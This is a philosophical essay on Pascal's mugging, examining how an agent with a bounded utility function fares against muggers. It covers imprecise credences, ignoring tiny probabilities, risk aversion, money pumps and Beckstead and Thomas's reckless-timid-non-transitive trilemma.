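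Giving a range of credences does not settle what to do, however. Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, shows that decision theory can accommodate imprecise credences and that Pascal's Wager can still succeed with them. If someone's credence in God is spread over the whole range between 0 and 1/100, an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost at every credence in that range. Benya's mugger offers only 19 utils, so if the agent's credence ranges from zero to 10^(−16), the highest values favour paying and the lowest favour refusing.

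The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing when its credence is a range. A cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest possible expected utility is higher. Both options have their lowest expected utility when p is 10^(−16), because a simulated past would mean the agent has lived a far shorter life than it thinks. If payment is certain to work, paying is better at that credence by almost 19 × 10^(−16) util, so the cautious agent pays.

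The result changes if the agent is also unsure whether payment works. If q1 and q0 could each be as low as zero, the worst case for either option is a simulated past with no extension. The only difference left is the five dollars, so a cautious agent keeps them. It would still pay if its probabilities were imprecise only about its own past and not about the mugger's powers.

An agent could also assign the story no probability at all, or a probability of exactly zero. Hájek and Jackson discuss both possibilities, along with infinitesimal and imprecise probabilities, in a chapter on Pascal's Wager. Without a probability, the agent has no expected utility to compare. Assigning zero lets it refuse, but a Bayesian who starts at zero can never be persuaded by evidence, even if the mugger walks through a wall.

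### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A different policy allows the credence to be positive but ignores it if it is small enough. Philosophers including Nicholas Smith, Bradley Monton and Petra Kosonen have discussed this idea. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* gives a precise version. You multiply a given probability of success by the number of deals with that probability you could make in your lifetime, and ignore such deals if the result is less than one.

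The reasoning behind this rule starts from repetition. A 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because someone who takes many such chances will average about ten cents each. Suppose instead that a deal has one chance in 10^21 of creating 10^100 happy lives. A person who took one such deal every second for sixty years would make about 1.9 billion of them and would almost certainly never see one succeed, so they would never get the average that was supposed to justify taking the deal.

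Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, makes a related point with a story about Satan and Pascal. Satan offers to toss a coin, giving humanity bliss on heads and fifty years of excruciating pain on tails. He will repeat the offer up to 20 million times, but the coin is so biased that the chance of ever getting heads is at most one in a googolplex. Pascal keeps accepting because the promised bliss is so vast, and humanity almost certainly gets a billion years of pain. Maximizing expected utility is therefore not always the policy most likely to turn out best, though Kosonen does not think this settles how one should choose.

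The rule gives strange results for Benya's agent because the threshold depends on the agent's lifespan. An agent that expects to make one such deal a year for TREE(100) years can ignore only probabilities below 1/TREE(100), so it can't ignore a credence of 10^(−16). If the mugger is right and the agent is about to die, it may have time for only one deal, in which case it can ignore any probability below 1. The agent has to decide how long it has left to live before it can apply the rule, and that is part of what the mugger disputes.

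A fixed threshold avoids this. If the agent ignores every probability below 10^(−15), it refuses a mugger whose story it gives a credence of 10^(−16). But the result of any such policy depends on how you divide up the possibilities. A commenter on the post imagined that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million different diseases. You would eat well if you considered the chance of getting at least one disease, which is more likely than not on the unhealthy diet, but badly if you ignored each disease separately.

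The same commenter proposed a lottery to exploit people who ignore chances of one in 10,000. Of the 10,000 tickets sold to them, 9,999 pay the holder a dollar, and one, chosen at random, requires the holder to pay 20,000 dollars. Everyone is happy to take a ticket, and together they lose 10,001 dollars.

Kosonen thinks that one kind of money pump, a series of trades that leads to a sure loss, is an especially difficult challenge. It exploits violations of Independence, the principle that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same in both cases. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million and prefers a ticket with a one-in-100,000 chance of a long life to a dollar. It will receive this ticket only if an event with a 1% chance occurs. Its overall chance of winning is one in 10 million, which it ignores,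 so it pays a small fee to receive a dollar instead if the event occurs. If the event does occur, the ticket's chance is one in 100,000 again, so the agent gives up the dollar and pays another small fee to get the ticket back. It has then paid two fees for a ticket it would have received anyway. If the event does not occur, it has still lost the first fee.

Even an agent that accepts these drawbacks can't always ignore the possibility that its past is false. In the earlier example, its credence that it was a billion years old and about to die was 3 × 10^(−10), which is 300,000 times the threshold of one in a quadrillion. The agent can dismiss the mugger's offer as too improbable and keep its five dollars only if it thinks he has less than about one chance in 300,000 of delivering what he promises. But suppose a medical treatment would have one chance in a thousand of saving the agent if it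 were a billion years old and about to die. The combined probability is 3 × 10^(−13), which is above the threshold, so the agent should buy the treatment even though it is almost certain that it is 4^^^^4 years old and perfectly healthy.

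## Should the agent simply pay, or give up the bound?

Disbelief, too, may fail to protect an agent near its bound. Perhaps the agent should pay, since by its own values five dollars are worth almost nothing. Paying may look foolish to us only because the money matters more to us. Or perhaps the payment shows that a bounded function misdescribes what we value and we should give up the bound, though the alternatives have their own problems.

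### Paying as insurance

The trade is easier to judge if we convert utils to dollars at a young agent's rate, say five dollars for 0.000001 util. The old agent loses 10^(−30) util by paying a liar, or 5 × 10^(−24) dollars. The mugger offers 19 utils, or 95 million dollars. One chance in 10 quadrillion of getting them is worth about a hundred-millionth of a dollar, which is tiny but still far more than the loss.

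The payment works like an insurance premium. A homeowner pays a little every year although the house will probably never burn down, and the old agent pays a little in case it is actually young and about to die, which would be terrible.

Agents that dislike risk therefore have more reason to pay. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a theory of risk aversion that Lara Buchak developed, risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility uses r(P) = P. A risk-averse agent might use r(P) = P². If Benya's agent refuses, it has 80 utils at worst and about 20 more with probability 1 − p, so refusing is worth

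80 + 20(1 − p)².

If payment is certain to work and simulated dollars are worthless, the agent has 99 utils at worst after paying, and paying is worth

99 + (1 − c)(1 − p)².

For small p, paying is better than refusing by about 38p − c, compared with 19p − c for a risk-neutral agent, so risk aversion halves the minimum credence at which the agent pays.

### A larger fee

The argument also works for fees larger than five dollars. All the fun the old agent has left is worth at most ε, so if ε is 10^(−30) util, the agent should hand over everything it owns at any credence above 5 × 10^(−32).

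Kosonen observes that a bounded agent is still vulnerable to muggers, because even a tiny chance of reaching the ceiling is worth something to it, but that it would at least not lose all its money. The second claim holds for an agent with much left to enjoy. But the bound limits the fee in utils, not in dollars. At a credence of 10^(−16), Benya's agent will pay at most about 2 × 10^(−15) util, and its whole fortune is worth far less than that, so it would give up all its money.

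The agent need not give everything to one mugger. It could divide its resources between having fun and searching for a way out of the simulation. Suppose that each doubling of the search budget raises the chance of finding an extension by one in a million if the past is simulated. At a credence of 10^(−16), a doubling is worth

10^(−16) × 10^(−6) × 19 = 1.9 × 10^(−21) util.

Suppose also that each doubling of the budget for fun adds 10^(−32) util if the past is real. When both benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, the agent does best to divide its budget between fun and the search in proportion to the value of doubling each. It should then spend about one part in 190 billion on fun and the rest on the search.

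This can begin early in a long life. Suppose the agent has the utility function on which each century closes half of the remaining gap to 100, and the same credence that it is really a hundred years old and about to die. It could then gain up to 50 utils from an extension, so doubling its search budget is worth 5 × 10^(−21) util. After about 7,400 years, all its remaining fun is worth less than that. Functions that give weight to longer lives delay the change, but they also give the agent remote prizes to search for.

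### Benya's case for accepting the diversion

Shulman had proposed spreading utility over many scales of life. In reply, Benya described the result, and Shulman agreed. If people reached one of the higher scales and wanted to act consistently over time, they would no longer live for the case they thought most likely. In a universe of size 3^^^3, they would spend almost everything on trying to "crack the matrix", even with no sign that they lived in one, and only a vanishingly small fraction on having fun.

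Benya nevertheless leaned towards accepting this, because a vanishingly small fraction of 3^^^3 still looks like 3^^^3 to anyone alive today. Even dividing 3^^^3 by a googolplex subtracts only about 2 × 10^100 from its exponent, a tower of trillions of threes. People could keep just one part in a googolplex of their resources for fun and still have more of it than anyone can now imagine.

The point about consistency is that, as their minds grew, people might come to see 3^^^3 years as a short life and regret having agreed to so little fun. Benya therefore expected people to design their future selves to keep finding the trade-off right. The alternative Benya had in mind was worse by present standards. An AI acting for humanity might put all its resources into looking for laws of physics that allow infinite life, so that people would almost certainly have no fun at all. Benya still thought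 the conclusion was far from obvious.

A small test can show whether someone shares these values. At birth, Benya's agent can compare two policies for its old age: searching, or enjoying its fortune. With a credence of 10^(−16) in the story, the policies differ in value by at most about 2 × 10^(−15) util. A penny is worth 2 × 10^(−9) util to the newborn, so it would not spend one to guarantee either policy. Anyone who would give a penny today to make sure that their very old self enjoyed its fortune must value that enjoyment at more than 2 × 10^(−9) util. For that person, Benya's function gives far too little weight to very long lives.

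This person could still have a bounded utility function that approaches its ceiling more slowly. But suppose that, however much fun they had already had, they would pay a penny for a long enough further stretch of it. Each stretch would then add at least 2 × 10^(−9) util, so enough of them would exceed any ceiling.

A defender of the bound can reply that our feelings about such numbers are poor evidence. In defense of unbounded value, Beckstead and Thomas similarly suggest that payoffs that keep growing are hard to comprehend, so perhaps we shouldn't trust our reluctance to gamble on them. If that is right, we also have little reason to trust our pity for an agent that has had 4^^^^4 years of fun and is now looking for a way out.

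### Repeated payment and money pumps

Kosonen qualifies the claim that a bounded agent keeps some of its money, because it may not hold if the mugger keeps coming back with the same offer. Suppose the mugger returns each day and says the last payment didn't go through. The agent loses 10^(−30) util with each payment if its past is real. Its credence in the mugger's claim starts at 10^(−16) and falls by a factor of ten after every broken promise. Before the sixteenth payment its credence is still 10^(−31), so it pays, but it refuses the seventeenth. If each excuse lowered its credence less, or if new muggers kept arriving with fresh stories, the agent could lose everything.

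Even so, this is not a money pump, because the loss is not certain. Benya's agent is better off for having paid if the mugger is honest. A swindler who knows that the past is real can be certain of a profit, just as an insurer could if it knew that a house would never burn. The agent doesn't know this, and by its own values each of its sixteen payments is a good bet, even though it will almost certainly lose them all.

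Agents with unbounded utility face a real money pump, which Kosonen takes from Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. It uses the St. Petersburg game, played for happy lives, and an improved version that always gives one more life. The agent starts with the improved game and, once it knows the result, can pay 100 dollars to swap that result for a fresh play of the ordinary game. It will always want to swap, because any result is finite and the expected value of a fresh game is infinite. It can foresee this, and it would rather keep the improved game than end up with the ordinary one and 100 dollars less. So it pays 50 dollars in advance to have the later offer withdrawn. It could have kept the improved game for free by refusing both offers.

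An agent with bounded utility has no such reason to pay. The ordinary game has a finite expected utility, and the agent will keep any result better than that.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, shows what one has to accept in exchange for giving up the bound. Their exact definitions are:

- **Recklessness:** for any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for certain.
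- **Timidity:** however strictly one defines "close together", there are a payoff x and two close probabilities, p and a slightly smaller q, such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
- **Non-transitivity:** there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The argument starts with a guaranteed payoff. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Repeating this trade can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. If each prospect is better than the one before and betterness is transitive, the last is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

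Their example resembles the Lifespan Dilemma. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. An agent that values each year at one util makes every trade, since each trade multiplies its expected utility by 9.99. The table shows the same trades for the utility function in which each century closes half of the remaining gap to 100, counting only the years on the ticket.

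| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 6.690 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 49.900 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 99.603 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 99.601 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 10^(−21) | below 10^(−19) |

The bounded agent stops after the third trade. It turns down nine thousand extra years to avoid a further risk of about one in a thousand, and would turn down any larger number for the same reason.

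Benya's agent is therefore timid, even when it pays the mugger, because no promise of more years would make it pay if its credence were below about 5 × 10^(−32). A reckless agent would pay at any credence above zero if the mugger promised enough years.

Timidity also causes problems when all the probabilities are modest. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a one-in-ten chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer proposes a change that looks like an obvious improvement: the machine will save 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. The next change raises the first figure to 100,000 and lowers the second to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. A timid theory may imply that this final machine is no better than the original, because the chance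 of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. It must then also imply that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, even though each one saves ten times as many lives when the machine works and loses only one more when it malfunctions.

The remaining option is to say that each of the devil's tickets is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas set this option aside. A person with these preferences who also prefers the first ticket to the last is open to a simple money pump. They will pay a penny for each of the 50,000 trades and another penny to swap the last ticket for the first, which leaves them with their original ticket and $500.01 less.

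### What the bound costs an altruist

Kosonen examines the bound under total utilitarianism. If total well-being can be arbitrarily large, a bounded agent must convert it into utils so that further well-being counts for less and less. Kosonen shows that this conversion conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

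The conflict arises even with one person. Suppose the function 100 × (1 − 2^(−w/100)) converts total well-being, w, into utility, and only Alice's well-being is at stake. A safe option gives her 100 units of well-being. A risky option gives her 210 units or none, depending on a coin toss. The risky option gives her 105 units on average, so it is better for her if what is good for her depends on her expected well-being. But the safe option has a utility of 50, and the risky one has an expected utility of ½ × 76.7 = 38.3. The bounded theory chooses the safe option, which is worse for Alice and better for nobody. Kosonen finds that the conflict persists if what is good for Alice depends on her well-being in a risk-averse way.

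An egoist such as Benya's agent can avoid this result, because its utils may measure how good prospects are for it. The conflict arises for someone who adds up well-being and then bounds the sum. But the conflict gives that person no reason to prefer ignoring tiny probabilities, since Kosonen shows that this policy also violates Ex Ante Pareto.

A floor on utility is harder to defend than a ceiling. In another of Kosonen's examples, one gamble creates many unhappy lives if a coin lands heads and gives one person a lollipop if it lands tails. A second gamble creates far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the unhappy lives in the first gamble already bring the world close to the floor, the bounded theory can prefer the second. Beckstead and Thomas likewise doubt that further years of a bad life become any less bad. But if utility has no floor, a mugger can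 extract payment with threats instead of promises.

Russell describes a utility function that is bounded for happy lives but has no lower bound for bad outcomes. It gives a world with n happy lives a utility of −2^(−n), which rises from −1 towards zero as n grows. Its attraction is that a known number of happy lives elsewhere never changes which option is better. It ranks one happy life for certain (−0.5) above a coin toss between none and two (−0.625 on average). If background lives make no difference, this ranking must still hold when we subtract one life from every outcome, and keep subtracting until every outcome is bad. The function must therefore keep getting steeper as outcomes get worse, so utility has no lower bound.

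The exponential function that lets an agent ignore its known past has the same defect. If each year of suffering counts as minus one year of fun, a newborn's utility is −100 for a century of suffering and −102,300 for ten centuries. If a mugger threatens the newborn with ten thousand years of suffering, and it gives the threat a credence of 10^(−16), its expected loss is about 10^16 utils, which dwarfs the 100 utils of the best possible life. Adding a lower bound would remove this danger, but the agent's known past could then change its choices again.

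Russell also describes a bounded theory that keeps distant events from affecting nearby choices by applying separate bounded functions to nearby and distant events and adding the results. If each function can contribute up to 50 utils, a splendid past in a distant galaxy uses up none of the 50 nearby utils, so the theory avoids the Egyptology objection. But when value in the distant galaxy is close to its bound, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here. An agent could similarly divide its life, with 50 utils for the years before some date and 50 for the years after. That would protect it from a mugger who came soon after the date, but the later years would eventually use up their own 50 utils.

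### What giving up the bound costs

Some of the problems with unbounded utility come from recklessness alone, even without maximizing expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff x₀. On a reckless theory, there is some x₁ so good that a ½ chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, some x₂ so good that a ¼ chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble pays x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, x₃ with probability ⅛, and so on. It is at least as good as a ¼ chance of x₂ and nothing otherwise, so it is better than x₁. By the same reasoning, it is better than x₂, x₃ and every other prize it could pay, so whoever plays it is certain to get something worse than the gamble itself.

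Russell connects results like this with the principle that if you would judge one option no better than another after learning the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, you should judge it no better now. The money pump above violates this principle because the improved game is better than the ordinary one beforehand, but each of its possible results is worse than a fresh ordinary game. Russell proves that anyone who accepts the principle must reject recklessness, provided they also accept that a prospect is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. A closely related principle, together with standard axioms, leads to maximizing the expectation of a bounded utility function.

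Russell doesn't treat this as decisive, because a weaker principle supports the opposite view. When two options are equally good if some event doesn't occur, this principle ranks them by how they compare if it does. Together with the requirement that a known background makes no difference, and some further assumptions, it implies recklessness about goods or its counterpart about evils. The function −2^(−n), for example, is timid about good outcomes because it has a ceiling, but it has to be reckless about bad ones.

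Reckless theories also give infinite payoffs complete priority. By definition, a reckless agent would give up any certain finite life for a tiny chance of a long enough finite one. An endless life would be better still, so the agent would make the same trade for an equally tiny chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession". Such an agent would search for remote chances of endless life from birth. Benya's agent at least enjoys a very long life before this search dominates its choices, unless it too gives extra weight to living forever.

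A reader of the LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* defended unbounded utility functions against such results, arguing that most of the problems come from combining an unbounded function with probabilities that give it no finite average. If extremely good and bad outcomes are improbable enough, every expected utility is finite. For example, an agent that values each year of life at one util and assigns a probability of 4^(−n) to a life of 2^n years has a finite expected utility. Any mixture of finitely many such gambles also has a finite expected utility.

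This reply explains how unbounded utility can be consistent with the usual axioms. Kosonen notes that the standard versions of those axioms imply a bound, because otherwise one could mix infinitely many prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, into a prospect of infinite value. That argument fails if only finite mixtures are possible. But de Blanc's theorem shows that an agent that gives every computable world some probability cannot make extreme outcomes improbable enough for its expected utilities to converge. The reply also doesn't help with the devil's tickets. Each ticket has two possible outcomes and a finite expected utility, yet an agent with unbounded utility still trades until it is almost certain to die that night.

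You may also be unsure whether your values have a bound. A natural approach is to weigh what each theory of value recommends by your credence in it. Suppose you are 99% confident in a function with a ceiling of 100 utils and 1% confident in one that adds a util for every year, on the same scale. A promise of a googolplex years is then worth about 1% of a googolplex utils to you, and the original Pascal's mugging works again. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on approaches of this kind, anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must be reckless. They mention other approaches that avoid the problem, but on this one a bound protects an agent only if it is certain it should have one.
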